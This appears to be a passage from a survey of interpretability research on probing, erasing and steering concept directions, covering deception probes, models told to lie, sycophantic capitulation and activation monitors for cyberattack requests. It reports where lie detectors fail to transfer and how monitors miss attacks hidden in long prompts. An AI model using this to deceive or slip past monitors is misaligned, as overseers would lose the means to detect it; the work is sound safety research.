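They also report that a corrected cosine between two probes predicts transfer almost perfectly, with $R^2 = 0.98$, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary one:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the test activations, so the formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. A probe therefore transfers to the extent that its scores agree with those of a probe trained on the target. This result is almost inevitable, because the second probe is nearly perfect, but it does show that ordinary cosines, including Luikham's 0.5, are at best a rough guide to transfer.

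Training can also change how closely a model's representations of different kinds of lie are related. Probes trained on plain truths scored 0.74 on flattering lies in the base version of Llama 70B and 0.62 in the chat version. If both versions have a single concept of lying, fine-tuning has made it harder to detect with a probe trained on plain truths.

### No shared concept, several or one

If models had no common representation of deception, each kind of lie would have its own cues, and how well a probe transfers would depend on how similar the two datasets look. That fits Hopkins and colleagues' results well, as well as the near-chance overlap between Yoo and Skapars' components. It fits less well with the original probe's success on insider trading, or with Luikham's near-perfect transfer from spontaneous to instructed lies. Someone who holds this view has to explain those two results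 by ingredients that the datasets share, such as a contradiction with the prompt or a reason to lie, both of which are present in these experiments.

The opposite view is that a model has one concept of deception and researchers have isolated it badly. This is hard to refute, because any failure can be blamed on the probe. But if it is true, a probe trained on varied enough examples should work on kinds of deception it has never seen. Varied training has helped probes work on new writing styles, but the results for new kinds of deception are poor so far. Training on more types of deception didn't help Hopkins and colleagues' detectors, and Ying and colleagues' joint probe was tested only on kinds of lies it had trained on.

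Most of the results are consistent with models having several related representations of deception. Luikham's two directions overlap by about half. Among Natarajan and colleagues' 16 probes, those for six types of deception, including evasion, forgery and white lies, gave almost interchangeable scores, while the probe for fake sources matched none of the others. We would also expect partial overlap from a concept with several parts. For example, a sandbagging model and a lying trader both give false answers, but only the trader is covering up something it did.

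This is the best-supported reading at present, but it leaves open whether deception has features of its own. If the related directions share only a component for "this statement is false" or "this answer contradicts the prompt", then they represent ingredients of deception. A harder transfer test would hold out an entire kind of deception and reverse the usual ingredients in it, for example by using true but misleading answers that no prompt asked for, alongside false answers that mislead nobody. None of these studies both holds out a kind of deception and reverses its ingredients.

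## Removing the concept or its ingredients

Unlike transfer tests, which change the texts a model reads, removal tests change its activations. They bear on whether the model uses a direction, meaning that its output changes when the direction is removed, and on whether that direction represents the concept rather than a sum of its ingredients. These claims are easy to confuse, but the first can be true without the second. For example, a network that warns of danger whenever a lion appears uses its lion direction, but that direction represents lions rather than danger.

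### Ways to remove a direction

To remove a direction $v$ of length 1, one measures how far the activations extend along it and subtracts that amount:

$$x' = x - (v \cdot x)\,v$$

Afterwards, $v \cdot x'$ is zero for every input, but a new probe may still detect the concept along other directions. Methods of linear concept erasure therefore try to remove all the information about the concept that a linear probe could use.

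The oldest of these methods still in wide use is iterative nullspace projection (INLP), from *Null It Out* (2020). It trains a linear classifier for the concept, removes the classifier's direction, trains another classifier on what is left, and repeats this until the classifiers do no better than guessing. Mean projection removes the difference in means instead, which takes one step for a yes-or-no concept. *LEACE* (2023) also subtracts a multiple of the difference in means, $\delta$, but chooses the amount differently. For a yes-or-no concept, its formula comes to

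$$x' = x - \frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x - \mu)}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta}\;\delta$$

where $\mu$ is the average activation and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how the activations vary together. The fraction is the score of a linear probe that corrects for this shared variation. One can also think of LEACE as three steps: rescale the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, project out the concept, and undo the rescaling. *LEACE* proves that linear classifiers can do no better than guessing exactly when every class has the same average activation, and that this formula achieves that with the smallest average change. According to *MidSteer* (2026), plain subtraction is equivalent to LEACE if the activations already average zero and vary equally and independently in all directions, which real activations don't.

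The network that stores "cat" along $(1, 0)$ and "happy" along $(1, 1)$ shows how much the choice matters. Suppose the four combinations of "cat" and "happy" are equally common.

| Method | Directions removed | What remains of "cat" | What remains of "happy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 2 | nothing | nothing |
| Mean projection | 1 | nothing | $(0, 1)$, half its squared length |
| LEACE | 1 | nothing | $(1, 1)$, all of it |

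INLP's first classifier detects "cat" along $(1, -1)$. Removing that direction leaves "cat" at $(0.5, 0.5)$, where a second classifier can still detect it 75% of the time. Removing the second direction also removes happiness. LEACE subtracts along the direction that stores "cat", by an amount equal to the best detector's output.

### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) erased properties from a model's activations to test whether the model used them. They worked with BERT, an older Google model that predicts words from the text on both sides. They checked that a probe could read a property, such as each word's part of speech, from the activations. They then erased the property with INLP and measured how much worse BERT became at predicting words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. They also gave the true labels back to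 the model, retrained its last step, and checked whether accuracy recovered.

A probe can accurately detect a property that makes no difference to the model's output. Probes identified the beginnings and ends of phrases with 83% to 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing, yet erasing this information from BERT's last layer left its word-prediction accuracy at 94%. Earlier layers may already have used the information. Across six properties, probe accuracy was essentially unrelated to how much erasing the property harmed word prediction.

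The random control turned out to be essential. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the experiments with better erasers. The table shows BERT's accuracy at predicting words, which was 94% before any removal.

| What they removed | Grammatical relations | Detailed parts of speech | Coarse parts of speech |
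|---|---|---|---|
| The property, with INLP | 9% | 15% | 73% |
| As many random directions | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| The property, with LEACE | 87% | 71% | 90% |
| As many random directions | 94% | 94% | 94% |

INLP removed hundreds of directions, and in two of the three cases removing random directions did more damage. A researcher who skipped this control would have concluded that BERT can hardly predict a word without grammar. LEACE gives a smaller, much more believable effect. The later rounds of INLP seem to achieve little besides this damage. In experiments on gender bias, *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) replaced those rounds with random projections and got similar results.

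### The paired test

Amnesic probing tests whether a model uses a property. Determining whether a direction represents a derived concept or a bundle of ingredients requires two removals. The first removes the ingredients and tests whether a newly trained probe can still detect the concept. The second removes the concept and tests whether newly trained probes can still detect the ingredients.

In the lion example, the bundle's direction is $d_H + d_E + d_U$. Removing the three ingredient directions removes it completely. Removing only the sum leaves each ingredient with two-thirds of its squared length, so a probe can still distinguish them. If the network has a danger feature along a fourth perpendicular direction $d_D$, then removing either danger or the ingredients leaves the other intact.

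| Concept after removing the ingredients | Ingredients after removing the concept | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Survives | Survive | The concept has its own feature, or someone missed an ingredient |
| Disappears | Survive | The direction is a bundle, or the removal came before the network computed the concept |
| Survives | Disappear | The concept's directions include the listed ingredients and something more, or its erasure removed too much |
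| Disappears | Disappear | The two share a direction, the data cannot separate them, or both erasures did general damage |

Changes in behaviour can't replace this comparison. Suppose the network does have a danger feature and issues a warning whenever that feature is active. A researcher who trains on the two extreme scenes gets the direction $d_H + d_E + d_U + d_D$, as before. Removing it from the scene with the lion on open ground sets all four components to zero, and the warning stops. This shows that the model uses something in that direction, but three-quarters of the direction's squared length comes from the ingredients.

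### What can spoil the result

The researcher removes only the ingredients on their list. If dangerous scenes also tend to contain people screaming, a direction for screams will still predict danger after the lion, the person and the missing glass are removed, and the bundle of ingredients will look like a separate feature.

Overlapping directions cause a similar ambiguity. Let the concept direction be $c = (1, 0)$ and the ingredient direction be $g = (0.7, 0.714)$, both of length 1, so that their cosine is 0.7. Removing $g$ from $c$ gives

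$$c' = c - 0.7\,g = (0.51, -0.50), \qquad \|c'\|^2 = 1 - 0.7^2 = 0.51$$

About half of the concept direction's squared length is left. This remainder, $c'$, may belong to a separate concept feature that overlaps with the ingredient $g$. But $c$ may just as well be the sum of $g$ and a second ingredient that nobody listed, in which case $c'$ is that second ingredient. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, so we can't tell from the size of a remainder what it represents. This also applies to the 40% of the pain direction left after removing fear and negative emotion. To find out what a remainder represents, we have to test it with controlled contrasts.

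With uncorrelated labels, LEACE could erase this ingredient without shortening the concept, as it did with "cat" and "happy". A concept and its ingredients are always correlated, however, and He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that this puts a limit on every linear eraser. Suppose that after we erase the hazard, some linear score still averages $k$ higher in dangerous scenes than in safe ones, and that among scenes with the same danger label the hazard makes no difference to it. Then its average over scenes with a hazard exceeds its average over scenes without one by

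$$\big[P(\text{danger} \mid \text{hazard}) - P(\text{danger} \mid \text{no hazard})\big]\, k$$

Erasing the hazard requires this difference to be zero. The bracket is positive, because there is no danger without a hazard, so $k$ must be zero. The erasure therefore either destroys the linear signal for danger or leaves the hazard readable among scenes with the same label. Even on the balanced set of eight lion scenes, the bracket is 1/4, and the difference in means for the hazard is $d_H + \tfrac{1}{4}d_D$. An eraser fitted to that difference therefore removes part of the danger feature, even if the model represents danger entirely separately from the hazard.

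He and colleagues found both problems in chest X-rays, where 88% of the images with a chest tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others. After LEACE erased the tubes, a classifier could still detect them among patients with the same diagnosis, and the diagnosis was harder to read. Their remedy instead erases the difference between images with and without a tube within each diagnosis, which restored most of the lost accuracy. This method requires examples of all four combinations of tube and diagnosis. Every dangerous scene contains a hazard, so a test of danger could fit the erasure only on the safe scenes.

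The result also depends on the layer at which we remove the hazard. The danger neuron computes $\max(0, H + E + U - 2)$, so if we remove the hazard before this step, the neuron gets $0 + 1 + 1 - 2 = 0$ and danger disappears too. The network then appears to represent only a bundle of ingredients, even though it has a danger feature. Repeating the removal at successive layers can expose this mistake, because danger should survive if we remove the hazard after the network has computed danger.

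Removing the concept at one layer has the opposite weakness, because later layers can compute it again from the ingredients. When Elazar and colleagues erased coarse parts of speech from any of BERT's first seven layers, probes at later layers were only 6 to 13 percentage points less accurate than usual. *LEACE* therefore introduces "concept scrubbing", which erases a concept at every layer and fits each eraser to activations that the earlier erasures have changed. Scrubbing parts of speech from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA raised its prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random directions had no visible effect. This suggests that the paired test should remove the concept at every layer, but remove the ingredients only after the concept has appeared.

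An erasure can also fail to remove a concept fully. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies et al., 2024) scores interventions for completeness, how fully they change the target property, and selectivity, how little they change other properties. Both scores run from 0 to 1 and come from separately trained probes. The test sentences were like "the boy with the keys ___ the door", where the verb must agree with "boy", not "keys". At BERT's last layer, INLP scored 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for selectivity. AlterRep, which uses the same classifiers to swap singular and plural instead of deleting the distinction, scored 1.00 and 0.72.

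Canby and colleagues, who didn't test LEACE, suggest that deletion does badly because every subject in an English sentence has grammatical number, so the edited activations correspond to no possible input. The scores are also harder to trust because the probes weren't trained on such activations. Either way, swapping one value for another seems better where possible. For example, "no hazard" describes a real scene, so a researcher can set the hazard to that value rather than delete the distinction.

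### Taking a truth probe apart

A probe direction can mix features that the model uses with others that it ignores. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) looked for both kinds in a truth direction for Gemma-2-9B. They gave the model factual statements and told it to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. Its answers were correct 40% of the time, but the direction separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. The direction therefore tracks something about the statements, not just the answer the model is about to give.

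The team split the activations into sparse autoencoder features and ranked them twice, once by how closely each feature's direction aligned with the probe and once by the gradient, which estimates how much a small change in the feature would affect the choice between "True" and "False". The two top-100 lists shared 12 features. Fewer than one would be expected by chance, but the output was not sensitive to most of the features that the probe weights heavily.

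The team then removed sets of 16 features. Removing features that ranked high on both lists changed 13% of the answers, compared with 6% for features that ranked high only for the probe and 1% for random features. Removing 54 shared features changed 27% of the answers. The probe-only features affected the probe's score more than the shared features did, which suggests that much of what changes this probe's score has little effect on the answer.

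The title somewhat overstates the results. Removing the whole probe direction changed 18% of answers, so the model does use it. Removing the 16 features that contributed most to the probe's score, taking their activation into account, also changed almost 18%. The probe was misleading mainly when the team judged features by alignment alone. The gradient ranking was no better on its own, since removing its top 16 features changed just 5% of answers. A 12% overlap with that ranking is therefore only rough evidence about which features the output depends on.

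Removing the shared features did not make the model honest, and its accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The model changed 86 of its 710 "True" answers to "False" (12%) and 4 of its 90 "False" answers to "True" (4%). The features supply evidence for "True", so removing them pushes every answer towards "False", whether or not the statement is true. Deceiving someone about a fact requires knowing the fact, just as honesty does. Removing evidence about truth therefore takes away what the model needs for both, and leaves the instruction to deceive in place.

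The team removed the features by setting them to zero, which probably also affects the size of the bias. Setting them to their average would remove the same information without shifting the average answer, as LEACE does by subtracting $\mu$.

None of this shows that the features represent truth, because how familiar or plausible a statement sounds could also separate true statements from false ones and serve as evidence for "True".

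### Where a probe's score comes from

Circuit tracing normally explains why a model produced a particular next token, by following the features that raised that token's score back through the model. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) applied it to the score of a concept probe instead, and compared the features behind the probe's score with those behind the next token's score on the same prompts.

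In Gemma-2-2B, removing the features found only in the toxicity probe's circuit reduced the probe's average score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token. Removing the features found only in the next token's circuit changed the token every time but changed the probe's score by less than 1. The two effects were less separate for truthfulness. Removing the features found only in the probe's circuit lowered its score from 41.9 to 29.8 and changed 25% of the tokens, while removing the features common to both circuits lowered the score to 2.9 and changed 67% of the tokens.

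Palit and colleagues conclude that representing a concept and producing output are separate computations. But they measured only the next token. After reading an insult in a harassment report, a model may continue with "removed" regardless of what it represents about the insult, then use that representation a sentence later. The result therefore shows only that the model didn't need the toxicity features to produce the next token.

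The features behind the scores look a lot like ingredients. Two first-layer features had the most influence on the toxicity score, one for insults about people's intelligence and the other for expletives and slurs. For truthfulness, an important feature responded to place names, which is useful for false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin". For reasoning, a feature for either-or questions appeared in the circuits of 71 reasoning prompts and no recall prompts. The most informative sentiment feature was about equally active on positive and negative reviews, so it seems to detect that a text is a review.

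The tracing alone doesn't show that these probes read bundles of ingredients, because a concept with its own feature also has ingredients upstream. Tracing the danger neuron backwards, for example, would lead to the lion. The two cases differ in whether the slur feature contributes to the probe directly or through a later feature that combines it with context. Removing the slur feature after the layer where that later feature forms would test this. The place names and the either-or questions are more worrying, since neither is part of truth or reasoning.

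### A direction for giving in

Some directions predict a behaviour, but removing them has no detectable effect. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) studied how models respond when a user objects to a correct answer to a factual question. They took questions on which a model gave in to some objections but not others, and computed the difference in means between the two cases within each question. They then removed this direction at every layer and tested the model on new questions.

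| Model | AUROC of the direction | AUROC needed to beat shuffled labels | Change in how often the model gave in (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | 0.580 | −2.1 points (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | 0.602 | +1.4 points (−2.0 to +4.8) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | 0.574 | −4.8 points (−8.3 to −1.2) |

All three directions predicted capitulation better than shuffled labels did, but only removing the most accurate one, in Qwen2.5-7B, had a detectable effect. The rate of giving in fell from 17.8% to 13.0%. Aamir and Bin Adil infer that a probe's accuracy predicts whether its direction has a causal effect, and that statistical significance doesn't. The claim about significance is well supported, but three models are too few to establish the claim about accuracy. The smallest model's interval is also wide enough to include an effect as large as Qwen2.5-7B's, so the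 lack of effect is a firm result only for Llama. Even Llama may use some other direction for capitulation that the difference in means missed.

There is good evidence that Qwen2.5-7B uses the direction, although about three-quarters of the capitulation remained after the direction was removed. It is less certain what the direction represents. Each question came with one objection of each type, such as an appeal to an expert or an expression of disappointment, so for any one question, the objections that worked always differed in type from those that failed. The direction may therefore partly represent the type of objection. It is unlikely to represent only that, because directions computed separately within each type all had positive cosines with one another, from 0.10 to 0.50 in this model.

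It could also represent deference to the user in general. If so, removing it should make the model less likely both to abandon right answers and to correct wrong ones when a user objects. The ablation test covered only questions the model had initially answered correctly, so it can't distinguish deference from capitulation.

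## Steering along a concept direction

Researchers can also add a direction to the activations instead of removing it. In the lion example, the direction is $v = d_H + d_E + d_U$. Adding it to the activations for an empty cage behind glass makes them the same as the activations for a lion meeting a person on open ground. If the network then issues a warning, it may be responding to danger, or only to the lion or the person.

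Steering is more informative if the researchers check the ingredients as well. Suppose the network has a danger feature, and they add only its direction, $d_D$. The network should then treat the cage as dangerous but still report, if asked, that it is empty. No text can create this situation, because a description can't change the danger without changing an ingredient. To pass this test, a direction has to change the target and leave its correlates alone. (A failure is harder to interpret, since a network that takes a cage to be dangerous might reasonably infer that there is something in it.)

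Many steering experiments test less than this. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that experiments can report a large effect on the target without measuring selectivity. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) uses stricter controls: vectors of the same length, vectors from shuffled labels, and vectors that disturb unrelated text equally. These rule out vector length and general disruption as explanations, but the effect could still come from a correlate, because a vector for a correlate also depends on the labels and could outperform all three controls.

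Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, estimated how likely a model was to give each possible answer to a question, then steered Gemma-3-4B with a vector built to favour correct answers. The vector favoured whichever answer the model was already more likely to give, correct or wrong, so it acted more like a control for confidence than for correctness. Probes trained only to predict which of two wrong answers the model was more likely to give still tended to pick out correct answers on new questions.

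Yu and colleagues propose that this explains concept directions for question answering in general. But some of the truth probes that von Klinski and colleagues tested perfectly ranked true answers above false ones, even when the false ones were more likely, so a truth direction does not have to follow likelihood.

### Moving one concept without the others

To measure selectivity, Mueller and colleagues generated about 380,000 sentences from a grammar and labelled each one for voice, tense, sentiment and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and about science. They could control how strongly two labels, such as science and positive sentiment, were correlated by including more sentences of some kinds. The test sentences didn't have these correlations.

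They trained probes and several types of sparse autoencoder on the activations of two small models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. The probes followed their concepts about equally well until the correlation between labels in the training data reached about 0.5, and got worse beyond that. This fits Klein's results, since two balanced labels that agree 90% of the time have a correlation of 0.8. Most autoencoder entries helped predict only one concept, but each concept was spread over many entries. Adding entries to a probe generally stopped helping much after about 10.

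Because the entries looked well separated, the team expected steering to be selective. For each concept value, they took the entry that correlated with it best and set it to five times its highest value in training. They used probes on the model's last layer to measure how far every concept moved. Their selectivity score divides the effect on the target by the total effect on unrelated concepts. The average score was between 0.25 and 0.84, depending on the model, the autoencoder and the training correlation. On average, then, the unrelated changes together exceeded the intended one. Since the total covers seven to nine other values, a typical unrelated value moved very roughly 15% to 50% as far as the target. In two settings, the most selective entry scored above 1.

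The test may exaggerate the problem. Five times the training maximum is far outside an entry's normal range, and probes can respond to such activations in ways that the model's output doesn't. The choice of entries may also matter. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) distinguishes entries that respond to a concept in the input from entries that affect the output. According to Mueller and colleagues, the two groups barely overlap, so an entry that detects science well may be poor at making a model write about it.

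The team also tested whether the entries interact. Two entries don't interact if the effect of steering both at once equals the sum of the effects of steering each one alone.

| Steering | Change in "science" | Change in "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| Entry A | +4 | +2 |
| Entry B | +1 | +3 |
| Both | +5 | +5 |

The effects add up exactly, but neither entry is selective. The real entries behaved similarly, in that the sum of their separate effects predicted their joint effect almost perfectly ($R^2$ of 0.98 to 1.00), even for entries that moved several concepts. Showing that two concepts' features don't interact is therefore not enough to show that the concepts are independent.

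However, none of the four concepts is built out of the others. For a derived concept, we should hope to find an interaction. On empty open ground, for example, the danger neuron computes $\max(0, 0 + 0 + 1 - 2) = 0$. Adding the lion or the person alone leaves it at 0, but adding both raises it to 1. If steering with two ingredients raises a danger signal by more than the sum of their separate effects, the network combines them somewhere.

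### Rival vectors with the same effect

A selectivity score covers only the concepts someone thought to measure. In *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, Xu and Sun (2026) instead compare each vector with one built in the same way for a rival concept. The two concepts are Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and utilitarianism, which judges it by the welfare it produces. They gave three models moral dilemmas with an instruction to apply one framework, and the same dilemmas with a neutral instruction to decide and give reasons. They built each vector from the difference in activations.

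A language model scored every steered response from 0 to 1 for its use of each framework. Let $Y_K(v_U)$ be the Kantian score under the utilitarian vector, and likewise for the others. The specificity of a pair of vectors is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\,Y_K(v_K) - Y_K(v_U) + Y_U(v_U) - Y_U(v_K)\,\big]$$

Effects that are equal for both vectors cancel out. In the main experiment, specificity was below a threshold of 1/12 for every type of vector in every model. That result is weak by itself, because the vectors were at most half their natural length and hardly changed either score. The table shows a fairer comparison, with vectors at twice their natural length and a second pair of rivals, an optimistic and a pessimistic tone. The prompt rows show the same measure when the instruction is in the prompt.

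| | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-3-7B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework in the prompt | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Framework vectors | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Tone in the prompt | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| Tone vectors | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.28 |

The tone vectors show that this kind of vector can pass the test. The 0.14 for frameworks in OLMo is less impressive than it looks, because both vectors lowered the utilitarian score and the Kantian one lowered it more.

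In one dilemma, a teacher who suspects a student of cheating can follow school policy or falsify evidence. Told to reason as a Kantian, OLMo wrote about universal laws and scored 1 for Kantian reasoning and 0 for utilitarian reasoning. With either vector at the main experiment's higher dose, it wrote nearly the same paragraph about fairness and due process as it did without steering. At the lower dose, about a fifth of the matched vectors in Llama and OLMo produced word-for-word identical responses, nearly all of which differed from the unsteered response. This evidence doesn't depend on a judge, which is useful because the study's two judges agreed only weakly on the Kantian scores.

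The vectors are interchangeable because they point in similar directions. We can write them as $v_K = s + d$ and $v_U = s - d$, where $s$ is what they share. In all three models their cosine is 0.85 to 0.90, so $d$ makes up only 5% to 8% of their squared length. The shared part closely resembles the direction for an instruction to apply some unnamed ethical framework. The tone vectors, by contrast, have a cosine of only 0.2 to 0.5.

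A vector that passes a test on its own target may therefore control the target's whole category. On the dilemmas used for development, three of the framework configurations raised their own framework's score by a useful amount and beat random vectors, but their specificity was close to zero. The gains didn't recur on new dilemmas. Tagliabue and colleagues ran the same kind of test when they compared pain with sadness, and the two vectors had similar effects on some of the choices.

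These models may still have separate representations of the two frameworks, since they distinguish them easily when the prompt names one. Steering with $d$ alone, well above its natural length, recovered 25–40% of the prompt's effect. Xu and Sun also copied the last token's activations at every layer from a prompt that named the framework, which recovered almost nothing. The instruction seems to work through the activations at its own tokens, which a vector taken from the last token doesn't include.

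### Validity and plausibility

An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, even if the conclusion is false. For example, if all canines are cats and all canines are dogs, then some dogs are cats. People and language models both tend to judge validity by how believable the conclusion is. In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) tested ten models on arguments of this form. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-32B when it answered without writing out its reasoning.

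| | Plausible conclusion | Implausible conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 100% | 61% |
| Invalid argument | 68% | 98% |

Researchers computed a validity vector by averaging a model's activations just before its answer for arguments it called valid, then subtracting the average for arguments it called invalid. They made a plausibility vector in the same way from single statements that the model called true or false. In the two models they examined most closely, the cosine similarity between these vectors was 0.48 to 0.64, compared with −0.17 to 0.13 between the validity vector and vectors for two unrelated concepts. Steering with the plausibility vector at some late layers reversed many validity judgments, and steering with the validity vector reversed plausibility judgments.

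Part of this overlap could come from the labels. The accuracies above imply that about two-thirds of the arguments Qwen2.5-32B called valid had plausible conclusions, compared with under 40% of those it called invalid. Subtracting one group from the other therefore adds some plausibility to the validity vector, even if the model represents validity and plausibility separately. But the labels can't be the main cause. When the models wrote out their reasoning, the bias almost disappeared, so the labels hardly depended on plausibility, yet the vectors still overlapped about as much.

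The same comparison complicates the claim that the overlap causes the bias. Models and prompts with more overlap tended to be more biased, but written reasoning removed most of the bias without removing the overlap.

The two vectors may share a general verdict, such as "this is right". Both steer well only in late layers, close to where the model answers "valid" or "true". The unrelated concepts were also yes-or-no judgments, so the answer format alone doesn't explain the overlap. But neither of those concepts involves calling something correct, so the comparison doesn't rule out a shared verdict. If a shared verdict explains the overlap, the model could still represent validity and plausibility separately in earlier layers, and steering would change the verdict without changing either representation.

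Bertolazzi and colleagues also tried to separate the concepts by adding the average activations on the validity task minus those on the plausibility task. At the best layer in Qwen2.5-32B, the average accuracy gap due to plausibility fell from 35 points to 7, while overall accuracy barely changed, from 81.6% to 82.2%.

### What a steering vector contains

Contrast prompts often differ in length, syntax and answer format as well as in the target concept, as *AutoLexSteer* (2026) notes, so a difference-in-means vector usually mixes the concept with these other differences. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) developed a way to split such a vector into parts. They paired each activation from the positive texts with the most similar one from the negative texts, subtracted the two, and trained a sparse autoencoder with only 16 entries on the differences.

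One of their vectors came from comparing answers to medical research questions with general instructions and answers. In one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, it had four main parts, which represented cell signalling, medical treatment, research studies and disease. Steering with the whole vector introduced different topics depending on the prompt, from mouse models to the fuel consumption of heavy traffic. To measure this, the team had a language model name the main concept that steering introduced into each of 128 responses, then computed how similar these descriptions were. The average similarity was 0.21 for the whole vector and 0.33 for the parts.

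The parts were more consistent on average in seven of eight settings. In the eighth, a vector for unsafe text happened to represent mostly cyberattacks, so it was already consistent. Some of the improvement came from selection, because language models had discarded parts that were hard to interpret or redundant. Randomly chosen differences also became more consistent after the same selection, though usually less so than the autoencoder's parts.

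The model may still have a general medical feature, even though these parts look like ingredients. An autoencoder limited to a few entries at a time can split a general feature such as "pet" among more specific ones, such as "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat".

### Different directions for reading and steering

A good probe can be a poor steering vector even if the network represents the concept cleanly. In the network that stores "cat" along $(1, 0)$ and "happy" along $(1, 1)$, the best probe for "cat" is $(1, -1)$. Adding this vector to the activations does more than add a cat, because

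$$(1, -1) = 2 \times (1, 0) - (1, 1)$$

Steering along the better probe's direction adds two units of "cat" and removes one of "happy". The difference in means, $(1, 0)$, is a worse probe but better for steering, because it adds only "cat".

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this in three models with a family of directions that runs between these two:

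$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\delta$$

Here $\delta$ is the difference in means, and $\Sigma$ measures how activations vary together among texts with the same label. In the cat example, if half of all texts are happy, the direction is close to $(1, -1)$ for very small $\lambda$, proportional to $(2, -1)$ at $\lambda = 1/4$, and close to $(1, 0)$ for very large $\lambda$. To keep the comparison fair, the vectors' strengths were set so that each changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount.

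For both truthfulness and sentiment, the best probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference in means. But steering worked best along directions closer to the difference in means. For truthfulness, the best probes had only 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the difference in means. For sentiment, the two steered about equally well, and directions between them did better than either.

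At the layer used for the main experiments, the best steering direction lay closer to the difference in means than the best probe did for both concepts in all three models, even with the same texts for probing and steering. Across ten layers per model, this held in 59 of 60 cases. The exact position of the best steering direction was less stable. With the same texts, the in-between directions lost their advantage for sentiment in two of the three models, and in Gemma the best truthfulness probe steered better than the difference in means.

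Successful steering is therefore poor evidence for a probe made from the same data, and a probe that fails to steer may still read the concept accurately. Sparse autoencoders already have separate vectors for reading and steering. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) describes the encoder as the detecting part, which computes how active an entry is, and the decoder as the generating part, which turns entries back into activations.

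### Whether later computation uses the change

Even a selective vector may only push the model towards certain outputs. If it changes a variable inside the model, later steps should compute with the new value. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested this in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* by training a model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. Part of the state is a yes-or-no value that depends on the order of the moves. They flipped this value in the activations without changing the written text.

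In two versions of the task, the model's next state followed from the flipped value 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% after equally complex random edits. Changing the next move usually changed the next state to match, which couldn't happen if the vector only promoted a particular answer.

Ordinary steering vectors for two language tasks, putting verbs into the past tense and translating English into Spanish, seemed to work without recreating the models' natural activations. They changed the answers only when they were 77 and 26 times as long, respectively, as the natural difference in activations between prompts that demonstrated the task and prompts that didn't. At natural length they had almost no effect, and neither did copying in the natural activations at that layer. These failures don't rule out an internal state for the task, because the models may spread this information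 over several layers or tokens.

Shih and colleagues could run their strictest test because they knew the rule that produces the next state. Danger has no exact rule, but one could still add a danger direction and vary the question. The model should answer "no" when asked whether children may go near the cage, and "yes" when asked whether a visitor should leave. A direction that only promoted "no", or words about danger, would fail on at least one of these questions.

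## Monitors built on concept directions

An activation monitor applies a probe to a model's activations while people are using the model, and raises an alarm when the score is high. This adds very little computation because the model already produces the activations, whereas having an equally capable second model read every conversation could double the computation. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe developing monitors for requests for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed the probes that Google has deployed in public versions of Gemini.

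### From token scores to an alarm

A monitor first scores every token, for example by projecting the token's activations onto a concept direction. It then pools the scores into one number for the whole text and compares that number with a threshold. Doubtful cases can go to a slower, more accurate check.

Pooling token scores into one score for the whole prompt is easy to get wrong. If ten neighbouring tokens in a 1,000-token prompt score 5 because they contain a harmful request, and the rest score 0, the average is only 0.05, so a monitor could miss the request. The maximum is 5, but a single stray token scoring 5 would give the same maximum, and longer prompts contain more stray tokens. If one token in 100,000 scores high by accident, a 900,000-token prompt will contain nine on average. A compromise is to average over every run of ten neighbouring tokens and take the highest average, which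 gives 5 for the request and 0.5 for the stray token.

Kramár and colleagues compared several methods on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their long prompts were mostly computer code, and none of the probes in the table had been trained on long prompts. An attention probe learns which tokens to weight most.

| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on ordinary long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
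| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 14% | 99% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 11% | 2% | 14% |
| Attention probe, weighted average over all tokens | 10% | 88% | 0% |
| Attention probe, highest average over ten tokens | 9% | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 9% | 6% | 0.7% |

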